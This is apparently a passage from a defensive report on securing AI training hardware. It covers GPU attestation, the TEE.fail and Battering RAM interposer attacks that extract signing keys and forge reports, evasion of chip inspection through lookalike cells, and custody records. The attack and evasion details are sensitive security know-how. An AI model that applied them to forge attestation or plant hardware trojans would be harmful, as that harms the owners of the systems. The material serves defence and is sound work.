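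Caliptra is a root of trust with an open-source circuit design and firmware that chip companies can build into their products. It uses DICE for its identity keys. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started the project, but that doesn't mean any particular Nvidia GPU contains Caliptra. Outsiders can check the published design for mistakes, but publication doesn't let a buyer confirm that the foundry made the circuit as drawn.

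### How Nvidia's GPUs use attestation

Nvidia built GPU attestation mainly for the confidential computing mode described earlier. The mode relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor. According to an article quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and the customer whose data it processes.

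On a Blackwell server with Intel processors, the customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts. Intel's technology for this is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the verifier checks an Intel report on the virtual machine together with an Nvidia report on the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after attestation succeeds.

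Nvidia's driver uses SPDM to authenticate the GPU and set up that session. Nvidia's recent ConnectX and BlueField network devices can also send signed firmware measurements over SPDM, which could expose the kind of altered network card described earlier. An operator has to request and check these measurements separately, because a valid GPU report doesn't cover the network card.

The switches between GPUs are a weaker point. On Nvidia's B300 servers, several customers can share the NVLink switches, each with its own group of one, two, four or eight GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a customer could check the processor's evidence, the GPU's protected mode and some signs of the network's health. The customer could not yet use attestation to check the software that manages the switches, its settings or the routes programmed into them. Encryption should keep a misrouted message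 secret, but the customer has to trust the operator to route it correctly.

Independent researchers also have trouble checking how the whole system works. An administrator can enable the protected mode without changing any applications, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, write that proprietary components, undocumented functions and complicated interaction between processor and GPU make the system hard to examine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes experiments on the GPU's kernel module, the system's only open-source component, and offers reasoned speculation about what the experiments could not reach. A customer who verifies an Nvidia report mathematically can therefore still know fairly little about the mechanism that produced it.

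### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that someone with the right private key signed a recent challenge and a set of approved measurements. If the key has never left the chip, this is good evidence that a genuine chip started approved firmware.

The measurements cover firmware and configuration, not transistors. An accelerator with a hardware trojan in its multipliers would produce the same hashes as a clean one. A foundry could also alter the root of trust so that it signed approved values no matter what firmware the chip had booted.

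A passive tap on a cable also leaves the report unchanged, because it doesn't alter the device at either end. Encryption can protect the data on the cable, and attestation helps only by confirming who holds the encryption keys.

Compromising the maker defeats attestation more completely, because the maker signs the certificates and usually supplies the approved values. An intruder who controlled both the signing and the values could make malicious firmware pass on every customer's machines. The laboratory could keep its own record of earlier measurements and investigate unexplained changes, but this would not help if the firmware was malicious from the first delivery.

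An attacker could also swap a genuine accelerator for another genuine one with approved firmware. The replacement would pass attestation unless the owner had recorded which device identity belonged in which server. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of large models with TDX and Nvidia's H100, excludes swapped GPUs from its threat model, along with devices attached to the memory bus. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's signed measurements don't show where a machine is.

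Attestation can also miss an intrusion that happens after start-up. A report on the firmware that started on Monday gives little evidence of whether an intruder exploited a flaw in it on Tuesday. An operator can repeat the check, but the start-up measurements may stay the same if the intruder changed only the running software.

### How TEE.fail extracted a key

All of this depends on the private key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such a key from an Intel server processor. The paper *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes using an interposer, a device placed between the processor and its memory to observe the signals.

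The memory was DDR5, the type used in recent servers. The processor encrypted everything it stored there, and the interposer could not decrypt it. But Intel's and AMD's memory encryption is vulnerable because it is deterministic, meaning the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted result.

Suppose a program repeatedly stores "yes" or "no" at one address. An observer might see 9f whenever the program stores "yes" and 42 whenever it stores "no". Once the observer learns what one 9f means, they can read every later answer at that address without the encryption key. Adding a fresh random value each time would prevent this, but the processor would have to store those values and fetch them for every read.

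Server processors gave up some protections to encrypt more memory. Chuang and colleagues compare them with Intel's earlier design for personal computers, which protected up to 512 megabytes. The server version can protect a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much, but without the same guarantees against someone altering data or replaying old data.

The researchers watched the processor sign an attestation report. The standard elliptic-curve method for this uses a secret one-time number, *k*, and the private key, *d*. In simplified form, part of the signature is

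*s* = (*z* + *rd*)/*k*,

where *z* comes from the message and *r* is the other part of the signature. The calculation takes remainders after division by a fixed large number. An outsider knows *s*, *z* and *r*, but still has two unknowns. If *k* leaks, the private key follows at once:

*d* = (*sk* − *z*)/*r*.

To calculate with *k* efficiently, the software first fills a small table in memory. It then works through *k* a few bits at a time, fetching the table entry for those bits. The researchers matched the encrypted values from each fetch to the ones they had seen as the software filled the table. The matches revealed *k*, and one signing operation was enough to obtain the key.

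The attack also required control of the server's operating system, but TEEs are supposed to protect data even when an attacker has that control. According to the article Schneier quotes, the attack takes three minutes, which presumably excludes the time needed to develop it and prepare the equipment.

### Forged reports and borrowed GPUs

Intel's system uses the extracted key, called a Provisioning Certification Key, to certify the keys that sign individual reports. With it, Chuang and colleagues could certify signing keys of their own and produce valid reports for software running with no protection. These reports could come from any computer, not just the one that had the interposer.

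The attacked processor had the status "UpToDate", which Intel's attestation service assigns to fully patched processors. A customer who followed the normal checks would have accepted the forged reports.

The researchers presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, so they did not need to extract a key from an Nvidia GPU. This worked because the protected virtual machine on the main processor connects an Nvidia report to the customer's session. Once the researchers could forge the processor's report, the customer had no reliable evidence that the GPU was in the same computer or that it was doing the customer's work.

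A fresh challenge doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can pass it on to the genuine GPU and return the signed answer. Relaying adds a delay that a location check would measure, but ordinary attestation doesn't measure response time.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network. One hosted notebooks for writing and running code, and the other was an interface to a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran without TEE protection.

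The researchers also showed that a malicious operator could extract secrets from BuilderNet, which prepares blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, and profit by acting on transactions before other users. In the Secret network, they read an application's own key directly from protected memory without forging a report, so better protection for Intel's attestation keys would not have stopped that attack.

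AMD's latest server processors were also vulnerable. They have a feature that hides encrypted memory from malicious software on the host, but it doesn't hide the signals on the memory bus. The researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside an AMD confidential virtual machine.

None of these demonstrations attacked a large training run, but the connection to AI training is fairly direct, since Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* lists training proprietary AI models among the uses of TEEs.

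### WireTap, Battering RAM and the falling cost

Two related attacks appeared shortly before TEE.fail. Both worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory and threatened Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protects individual programs.

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Reads encrypted data | Extracts Intel attestation keys |
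| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects access to memory | Reads and writes protected memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Reads encrypted data | Extracts Intel keys and forges reports; extracts a program's keys on AMD |

WireTap used the same principle as TEE.fail, and some of the same researchers worked on both. Battering RAM came from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory, which lets an attacker reach protected data through an address that appears harmless. Intel and AMD had issued software fixes for BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team, but Battering RAM got past the start-up checks.

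KU Leuven puts the cost of the Battering RAM device at less than €50. The TEE.fail interposer cost under $1,000, including second-hand equipment. The setup in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, cost about $170,000, according to Chuang and colleagues. That earlier attack exploited unencrypted address signals to infer secrets from the pattern of addresses a program used.

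RAND's SL1 assumes an amateur attacker with a budget of up to $1,000. An amateur would still struggle to develop TEE.fail from scratch, because the researchers had to work out how the processor spreads data across its memory modules and control the timing of the protected software. Copying a published attack is easier, and the price disproves the old argument that only a well-funded laboratory could afford one.

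### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD both replied that such physical attacks are outside the scope of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research covers fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, but does not change the company's position.

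Intel fairly points out that it disclosed the limits in advance. Its response to WireTap and Battering RAM cites a 2021 paper explaining that, against an attacker with physical access, this memory encryption gives limited secrecy and no protection against altered or replayed data. But SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD TEEs* describes TEEs as protection even against malicious insiders, some of whom have the physical access needed to open a server.

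The makers' position is reasonable for a cloud customer whose provider is trustworthy and has good physical security. The TEE can still protect the customer from other tenants and from remote intruders who control the host's software. It offers much weaker protection from the provider itself, the party some customers want to exclude.

A dishonest provider could extract a key from one processor in a workshop and use it to forge reports for unprotected machines elsewhere, without attaching an interposer to the customer's server. One stolen key could in principle forge reports for all 1,250 servers in the earlier cluster. The customer might notice that the servers shared a single identity if it recorded the platform certificate behind each report, but not if it checked only whether each report was valid.

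A laboratory that owns its building has better grounds for excluding outside physical attackers from its threat model, because it controls the doors and has no reason to deceive itself. It still has to consider its own technicians, cleaners and repair contractors, some of whom open servers regularly.

Defence is weakest when equipment is intercepted before delivery. A buyer can't guard a server while it is in someone else's warehouse, and the attack may be over by the time the server reaches the laboratory. KU Leuven says attackers could get the necessary access through data centre maintenance staff or state surveillance of the kind Edward Snowden revealed. It adds that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

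Even a new server may contain the secrets used to generate its future attestation keys. A spy service could try to extract them and then send the server on to the buyer without adding an implant or altering its firmware. Whether a stolen key stayed useful would depend on how the buyer set up and registered the machine.

The spy service would also need access to the laboratory's network to use the key. It could then, for example, impersonate the server when another machine was about to send the weights to that server. There seems to be no public case of this. But the buyer couldn't rule the attack out by checking the server's attestation, because the attacker could forge it.

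### Fixes and new attacks in 2026

Chuang and colleagues write that Intel told them it can't change the memory encryption of current processors through a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor's internal instructions. They expect interposer attacks to remain practical for the foreseeable future. A proper fix would need new processors with non-deterministic encryption.

Intel offers an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6. Intel says the mode can provide additional protection against attacks that redirect memory addresses, such as Battering RAM. It doesn't protect against TEE.fail, because detecting altered memory doesn't stop an attacker from observing it.

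Some services now also check where a processor is. Chuang and colleagues describe efforts to confirm that a TEE is in a secure cloud facility, and a stricter approach that accepts only listed processors. Intel similarly suggests that platform owners identify the certificates of the machines they control. A service using an approved list would reject a key extracted from a hobbyist's server, but would still accept one copied from a listed server before delivery.

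*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* proposes identifying a GPU by small differences in its memory timing, together with its location on the network. The method needs no key from the maker and works on a consumer Blackwell card. It might help detect a borrowed GPU, although the timing fingerprint may be less reliable against an attacker who tries to imitate it than in an experiment.

A May 2026 attack weakens the makers' argument in a different way, because it needs no interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. The researchers first ran their own code on the chip's security processor, then exploited a flaw in access to its fuses to extract a root secret.

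AMD's processors use a root secret to calculate the key that signs attestation reports. The key changes with the firmware version, so a security update is supposed to make a key stolen from the old version useless. But an attacker who has the root secret can calculate the new key too, and could then use it to sign a false report that the processor has the latest fixes.

This attack shows that an owner can't treat attestation as secure just because the server is behind a locked door. It targets one older generation of processors, and it doesn't show that current ones have the same flaws.

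### What SL5 requires of accelerators

The draft SL5 standard addresses dependence on the main processor by making the accelerator a separate security domain. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to prove its identity directly to whoever supplies the data. Accelerators would also authenticate each other before exchanging data, without relying on the host.

| SL5 requirement | What the accelerator must do | Position on Nvidia Blackwell |
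|---|---|---|
| Own root of trust | Keep identity keys where the host can't reach them, and attest to its firmware | Nvidia provides a hardware identity and signed measurements |
| Memory isolation | Deny the host access, even if an intruder controls the host | Depends on the main processor's TEE |
| Code verification | Run only signed code, including the small programs that do the calculations | Depends on the main processor's TEE |
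| Encrypted links | Protect all data sent to other accelerators | Available in the protected mode |
| Tamper protection | Protect the computing cores and memory from physical attack | Physical attacks are outside the commercial threat model |

TEE.fail shows why the second and third rows matter. If the customer encrypted the weights for a key that only the genuine accelerator held, an attacker could use that accelerator's report but couldn't decrypt the weights elsewhere. The main processor would handle only encrypted data, so forging its report would gain the attacker much less.

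Thiergart and colleagues require the accelerator to cut off the host's access before decrypting incoming data, and to encrypt the results before restoring access. Otherwise, a compromised host could read the data while it is unencrypted.

Signed code isn't enough either, because a compromised host could run approved programs in a harmful order, which the draft calls a composition attack. For example, one program might legitimately copy weights into a working area, and another might legitimately export that area's contents. Run one after the other, they would export the weights.

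Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to prevent this. The accelerator's firmware could enforce an approved sequence of operations, or developers could combine many operations into larger programs and verify that none of them leaks data, alone or together. The second method doesn't need the chip maker's help, but it gives developers more work. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether either method is practical for training and other normal uses.

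Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does not require the customer to trust the main processor. It controls memory access on the accelerator and attests to the sequence of tasks. This is evidence that the approach is possible, though the design is far from deployment on tens of thousands of commercial accelerators.

Tamper protection is probably the hardest requirement to add later. The accelerator has to work on unencrypted data, so protecting only the small circuit that holds the keys would leave the weights exposed. The draft leaves the exact method to a risk assessment and mentions erasing sensitive data when the device detects tampering.

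Attack detection could become expensive, because each false alarm could interrupt training. If each accelerator had a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of wrongly detecting an attack, a cluster of 10,000 would have a false alarm about every ten days. An attacker might also trigger alarms deliberately to stop a run.

The draft also tells operators to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests should confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Testing 100 units out of 10,000 would probably reveal that a feature was missing from the whole design, but the sample would have only a 1 percent chance of including one particular altered unit.

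Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators are available. Laboratories must negotiate the features they need with chipmakers before a chip's design is final. Even then, a chipmaker's tamper protection doesn't help until it is in place. According to the draft, an attacker who can modify the chip during manufacture could install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection.

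## Inspecting hardware for tampering

A server can pass attestation even if someone has soldered an extra chip to its circuit board or altered its accelerators at the factory. A buyer has to examine the hardware itself to find such changes. The quickest checks take minutes per server, and the most thorough one destroys the chip.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss | What the inspector compares against | Does the unit survive? |
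|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals and serial numbers | Opened crates, swapped units | Changes made before sealing; copied seals and labels | Shipping records | Yes |
| Signed parts list | Missing or swapped parts | Parts that report no identity, or a false one | A list signed by the maker | Yes |
| Photographs and X-rays | Added, missing or unusual components | Lookalike chips; altered firmware | A trusted board of the same model | Usually |
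| Electrical measurement | Changes to wiring and components, sometimes to chips | Changes smaller than normal variation | Trusted units, or earlier readings from the same unit | Usually |
| Destructive chip imaging | Altered circuits | Circuit cells that look alike; changes in layers nobody photographed | The chip's design files | No |

### Seals and serial numbers

On delivery, a buyer can check that the seals are intact and the serial numbers match the order. At five minutes per server, this would take about 104 hours for the 1,250 servers in the earlier cluster.

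These checks may catch a careless thief or reseller, but a spy service can probably get past them. The NSA repackaged the equipment it intercepted, and the smugglers in the Supermicro case allegedly moved serial number stickers onto dummy servers. Numbered seals work better if the maker sends the numbers and photographs of the closed crate separately from the shipment, because an attacker then has to copy those particular seals instead of fitting new ones. Seals can't reveal changes made before the crate was closed.

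### Signed parts lists

A maker can also give the buyer a signed electronic list of the parts in each server. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, describe a prototype that NIST built with companies including Dell, HPE and Intel. The guide is part of NIST Special Publication 1800-34. The check works roughly like this:

1. At the factory, the maker lists the server's parts and signs the list. The list also identifies the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own secret key.
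2. The buyer gets the list from the maker's website or the server's own storage, and checks the signature.
3. Software confirms that the server contains the TPM named in the list.
4. The software scans the server's parts and compares them with the list.

If someone replaced a memory module during shipping, the new module's serial number would not match the one on the owner's list. A legitimate repair would cause the same mismatch, so the owner has to update the list after every repair. Diamond and colleagues recommend keeping a new machine on an isolated network until it passes inspection.

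Intel's scanning tool read details of the processor, memory modules, drives, power supplies and network devices, among other parts. A laboratory would also want to scan its accelerators.

Many parts report only a serial number, which a fake part could copy. Seagate's drives gave better evidence in the prototype because each signed a challenge with its own key, as an accelerator does during attestation. The scan would not find an implant that only reads signals on a wire, because such an implant doesn't report anything.

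Diamond and colleagues did not have a team of attackers try to defeat the prototype. They also limited it to what a customer can check electronically, which excludes seals and visual inspection. The prototype is good evidence that makers can supply such lists, but it doesn't show how well the lists would work against a spy service.

### Photographs and X-rays of boards

Inspectors can look for an implant by comparing the circuit board with a trusted board of the same model. Software can search ordinary photographs of the two boards for differences in their components and markings. X-rays can reveal wiring and components hidden between the board's layers.

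The trusted board, often called a "golden" sample, can be hard to get. Harrison and colleagues explain that data sheets rarely describe a component's appearance in enough detail to be used instead of a trusted sample, and that genuine parts vary in size. If someone at the factory added the same implant to every board, the trusted sample would contain it too.

An attacker can also disguise the implant as a legitimate component. Trammell Hudson's design, described earlier, replaces a resistor with the implant, so counting the components would not expose it. Harrison and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how closely a malicious chip could resemble a genuine one in camera or X-ray images.

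### Electrical measurement

Electrical tests can find some changes that are hard to see. Counterfeiters sometimes copy a board's layout exactly but fit cheaper components, and such a board can be very hard to tell from a genuine one by eye. *PDNPulse* (2022) describes a way to recognise a board by the electrical behaviour of the network that supplies its power.

Many of these tests measure impedance, which is how strongly a circuit resists an alternating current. For a simple capacitor, a component that stores charge, the impedance is

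*Z* = 1/(2π*fC*),

where *f* is the frequency of the current and *C* is the capacitance. Suppose an implant adds 1 picofarad of capacitance to a wire that already has 10. The impedance falls by about 9 percent, which is easy to measure. If the implant sits next to a capacitor of 100,000 picofarads, the change is only 0.001 percent and normal variation would hide it.

Measuring impedance at higher frequencies helps inspectors examine the chips themselves. *ChipletQuake* (2025) explains that the voltage regulator and other parts outside the chip dominate the impedance at low frequencies, while structures inside the package dominate at very high ones. Altering a chip's logic gates or wiring can change its capacitance, and therefore the impedance.

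A chip's power use can also reveal tampering. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes a test for microcontrollers, which are far simpler than accelerators. The researchers recorded the power that normal devices used during a standard task and trained a model on the recordings to recognise unusual behaviour. The method requires devices that the inspector already trusts, but no examples of tampered chips.

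Small trojans are much harder to find this way. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), such measurements could typically detect a trojan only if it was at least 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the size of the original circuit. The trojan from Warnecke and colleagues, at 0.24 percent, is above that range, while the smallest one from Amgain and colleagues, at about 0.01 percent, is at its lower end. In a chip with 100 billion transistors, 0.01 percent is still 10 million transistors, which is more than enough for a trojan. Methods have probably improved since 2015, but chips have also grown.

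Some electrical tests can continue after installation. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) mentions an experiment that used radio waves to detect tampering inside a running server. A system like this could warn the owner if a technician later added a device, but it would not reveal an implant already there when the owner took the first reading.

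### Photographing a chip's circuit

Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested a much more detailed kind of inspection in *Red team vs. blue team* (2023). They had the design files for four real chips, made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. A smaller nanometre number generally means smaller circuits.

The researchers could not alter the finished chips, so they made 40 small changes to the design files. This created the same kind of mismatch between chip and design that a real trojan would. The inspectors did not know what the changes were or where to look. They removed material from the chips to expose the lowest layers, took several thousand electron microscope images, and used software to compare each standard cell (a small ready-made piece of circuit) with the design files.

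Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that researchers found 37 of the 40 changes to the chips. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

In 24 of the 40 changes, the researchers had replaced one standard cell with another. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, analysed the same images with a new method and compared the results for these replacements:

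| Process | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The overall success rate in 2023 was 92.5 percent, but it was only 50 percent for replaced cells on the smallest chip, where six examples are too few for a precise rate. The newer method found all 24, though it did badly on false alarms at 65 nanometres because it mistook bright flaws in the images for parts of the circuit. Dorschel and colleagues say it reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but their table shows a reduction on only two.

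### Cells that look the same

The new method identifies cells by their vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots. A careful attacker could therefore evade it by swapping cells that do different jobs but have matching via patterns. Dorschel and colleagues found five such pairs at 28 nanometres, one at 40, one at 90 and none at 65, although some 65-nanometre cells came very close to matching.

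Many of the most similar pairs of cells do opposite things. For example, an XOR cell outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell outputs 1 when they are the same. Replacing one with the other inverts the output without changing the surrounding wiring.

To show what this could do, the researchers altered the design of Ibex, a small processor. Two swaps in the 28-nanometre version gave every program full privileges, so any program could read protected secrets such as encryption keys. They tested this only in the design files and did not manufacture the chip. The trojan had no trigger, so a tester could notice it when an ordinary program gained access it should not have.

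Chip designers can prevent these swaps by not using the cells that look alike. For the 28-nanometre Ibex design, leaving out nine types of cell increased area by only 0.013 percent and power use by only 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. The designer has to make this choice before manufacture, so a laboratory buying finished accelerators can only ask the designer to do so.

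### Modern chips and packages

Leading accelerators are made with processes labelled 3 to 5 nanometres. The labels no longer measure a single feature, but the circuits are much smaller than anything in the 2023 study. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum hoped that better microscopes, cleaner rooms and machine learning would catch the changes they had missed. Dorschel and colleagues think better images will help but won't be enough, because cells become more alike as they shrink. They expect this to continue below 28 nanometres, though they studied only one set of cells at that size and none smaller.

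False alarms are also a serious problem for large chips. The 2023 rate was about one false alarm for every 3,000 cells, so a chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000. At one minute each, checking them would take one person 5,500 hours, or around three years of full-time work.

The inspector also needs the chip's design files to compare with the chip itself. Nvidia could make this comparison for its own accelerators, but a customer would need access to the files, which are among Nvidia's most valuable secrets. Without them, a customer could compare two accelerators from the same factory, but both might contain the same trojan.

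X-rays could in theory show a chip's circuit without destroying the chip, but according to Dorschel and colleagues, the sharpest X-ray methods still need a synchrotron, a very large research machine that produces intense beams. Infrared imaging is easier to use but shows less detail. Some electron microscope techniques show how the maker treated the silicon, which can distinguish cells that look the same in ordinary images, but using them across a whole chip would be expensive.

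An accelerator's package contains many chips. For example, a package with two processor chips and eight memory stacks, each 12 chips high, has 96 memory chips. Inspecting one processor chip and finding no changes doesn't rule out tampering in the other chips. An X-ray might reveal an extra chip, but probably not a small change inside a genuine one. *ChipletQuake* proposes measuring impedance from inside the package to check the chips and the layer that connects them. The maker would have to provide the sensor, and a malicious manufacturer might alter the sensor too.

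### Whether boards need better inspection

Harrison and colleagues argue that much research on board inspection is motivated by the wrong problem. Papers often justify new inspection methods by citing interdiction, Bloomberg's disputed Supermicro story or the chips people add to games consoles to play pirated games. In their 2025 review, presented at the USENIX Security conference, they found that most of these attacks succeeded because the device lacked basic protections or implemented them badly. All three researchers had also worked on one of the papers they criticise.

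An alternative to inspection is security architecture, which means designing a device so that its chips authenticate each other, encrypt the data they exchange and check stored code before running it. If a wire carries properly encrypted and authenticated data, an implant can't read the data or change it undetected, however small or well hidden the implant is. Inspection works only if the inspector finds the implant, and there are few good measurements of how often inspectors would succeed.

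Harrison and colleagues use Microsoft's Xbox consoles as their main example. The first Xbox sent secret start-up code unencrypted between two chips, and hackers recorded it. Microsoft then changed the key but not the hardware, so hackers could read the new key the same way. The next console was better protected but still had flaws, including a start-up check that attackers could skip by briefly disturbing the processor. Microsoft fixed these problems in later versions. Harrison and colleagues know of no successful tampering attack on the Xbox One, whose main chip treats every other part of the board as potentially compromised.

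This is good evidence that better design can defeat a large community of determined hobbyists, but weaker evidence that it can defeat a state with a billion dollars to spend. Harrison and colleagues accept that such an attacker may tamper with the chips themselves. Tehranipoor, one of the three, said at a 2024 NIST workshop that finished chips still need checking, whatever security measures the designers used earlier (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024, *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain*).

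Some parts of a board, such as power regulators, fans and simple switches, can't use encryption or check a signature. In one experiment described by Harrison and colleagues, a few extra components switched off a cooling fan after it had been running for a while. A dishonest board maker could also make a copper connection too thin, so that it eventually breaks. Either attack could stop a server during a training run, and security architecture would not prevent them. It also would not prevent an implant that only draws power from the board and broadcasts its location or nearby conversations.

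Inspection is also one of the few defences a buyer controls. A laboratory can't redesign the BMC in a server it has ordered, and the three rounds of patches for Supermicro's firmware show how long it can take a maker to get one check right. Opening the server might reveal an interposer like the one in TEE.fail, though not if the attacker has already removed it.

Harrison and colleagues would choose security architecture if a device could have only one defence, and that seems right for data and firmware. They recommend inspection for the parts that architecture can't protect, and as a backup in case the architecture has a flaw. For a laboratory, that means asking manufacturers for better designs while still inspecting the servers that arrive.

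### How many units to inspect

Inspecting every part of a large cluster in detail would take too long, so a laboratory might examine a random sample. If it inspects a fraction *f* of the units, an inspector recognises an altered unit with probability *p*, and there are *k* altered units, then the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − *pf*)ᵏ.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 units are altered and the laboratory inspects 500 at random. If inspectors recognise every altered unit they examine, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If they recognise only half, the chance falls to 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 percent.

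The number of altered units makes a huge difference:

| Altered units among 10,000 | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one, if inspectors never miss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 10 | About 2,600 |
| 100 | About 295 |
| 1,000 | 29 |

If there is only one altered unit and inspectors recognise half of such units, even inspecting all 10,000 gives just a 50 percent chance.

False alarms add to the work. If inspectors wrongly suspected 1 percent of clean units, they would raise about 26 false alarms in a sample of 2,600 and find, on average, fewer than three units that had been tampered with.

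Random sampling is a poor defence against a spy who needs to tamper with only one device, such as a server with a beacon or a network card that can read checkpoints. It works much better against a saboteur who has to corrupt many accelerators, because all-reduce averages their gradients. But a saboteur who only wants to crash the run may need to corrupt very few.

Destructive imaging also destroys each chip it inspects. A server with eight GPUs costs $550,000, or roughly $69,000 per GPU, so destroying 29 would cost about $2 million and destroying 500 would cost about $34 million. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single altered unit among its 10,000 accelerators, the laboratory would have to destroy 9,500 of them. If a foundry had put the same trojan in every chip, however, inspecting one would be enough, provided the inspectors recognised the trojan.

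A laboratory is more likely to detect a spy's tampering if it inspects all the devices that would be most useful to a spy. These include the servers that administrators use, the switches in front of checkpoint storage and the equipment that controls outgoing traffic. There are far fewer of these devices than accelerators. For everything else, the laboratory should choose a sample itself after delivery, so that nobody in the supply chain knows in advance which units it will open.

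## Keeping hardware trustworthy from purchase to disposal

A server that passes a thorough inspection can have a different network card a few days later. Over the next few years, technicians will open it, update its firmware and replace its parts, and eventually it will leave the building with whatever data it still holds. To keep trusting it, its owner needs to know who has had it, what they changed and what each check found.

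### The custody record

Suppose a laboratory orders 1,250 servers with eight accelerators each. The custody record for server 417 starts with the purchase order, before the server exists. Each later entry gives the date and place, who handed the server over, who received it, which parts it contained and whether it passed its checks. Where possible, the record identifies parts by the secret keys they use for attestation, because someone can move a serial number sticker from one machine to another.

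An insider might edit the record to hide a swapped part. To expose such edits, the laboratory can store a hash with each entry,

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *eᵢ*),

where *eᵢ* is the entry, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous hash and ‖ joins the two together. Changing entry 12 changes its hash and every later one. If an auditor outside the hardware team keeps a copy of the latest hash, the edit will show. Thiergart and colleagues require tamper-evident logs for checks on accelerators, and the same method would suit custody records. It can't stop a technician from writing a false entry in the first place, so a second person needs to witness the riskiest steps.

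AI laboratories appear to have no agreed procedure for protecting a server throughout its life. The procedure below combines parts of the SL5 draft, the checks from earlier sections, and ordinary practice for tracking valuable equipment.

| Stage | Who checks | What they record | If a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier selection | Purchasing and security staff | Owners, factories, subcontractors | Choose another supplier, or plan extra checks |
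| Contract | Lawyers and security engineers | Security features, testing rights, repair terms | Renegotiate, or record the gap |
| Factory | The maker, perhaps with the buyer's inspector | Signed parts list, firmware hashes | Hold the batch |
| Shipping | Shipper and carrier | Seal numbers, route, each handover | Stop the delivery and trace the gap |
| Quarantine | Receiving staff | Photographs, condition of seals | Leave the server switched off and call security |
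| Acceptance | Security engineers | Parts scan, attestation, test results | Reject the server and recheck its batch |
| Installation | Two technicians | Rack position, cables, device identities | Keep it off the training network |
| Operation | Monitoring software and security staff | Firmware measurements, faults, each opening of the case | Isolate the server and save the evidence |
| Repair | A technician and a witness | Part removed, part fitted, reason | Send the server back to quarantine |
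| Return to the maker | Security staff | What the part could hold, how they erased it | Keep the part and destroy it |
| Reuse | Old and new owners | Erased data, reloaded firmware, cancelled access | Destroy the parts that still hold data |
| Destruction | A witness | Identities read just before destruction | Treat the unit as stolen |

### From the supplier to the loading dock

The laboratory can learn a lot about a supplier before it orders anything. *Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to US developers, recommends asking before buying equipment where it comes from and who can see or control the systems the site depends on. Those systems include cooling and building-management software as well as servers.

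Thiergart and colleagues want an inventory of suppliers that lists what each one provides, which systems use it and how critical it is. If a maker of power supplies later turns out to have shipped altered units, the laboratory can use the inventory to find every rack that contains one, without staff having to open the racks and look.

The purchase contract is the buyer's main chance to secure rights it will need later. It can allow the buyer to test accelerators before accepting them and to keep failed drives. It can also require the seller to report certain changes, such as a move to a different factory. NIST's general control on inspection lists such a move, along with new packaging and a different seller, as a reason for closer inspection, but the buyer can act on it only if it knows about the move.

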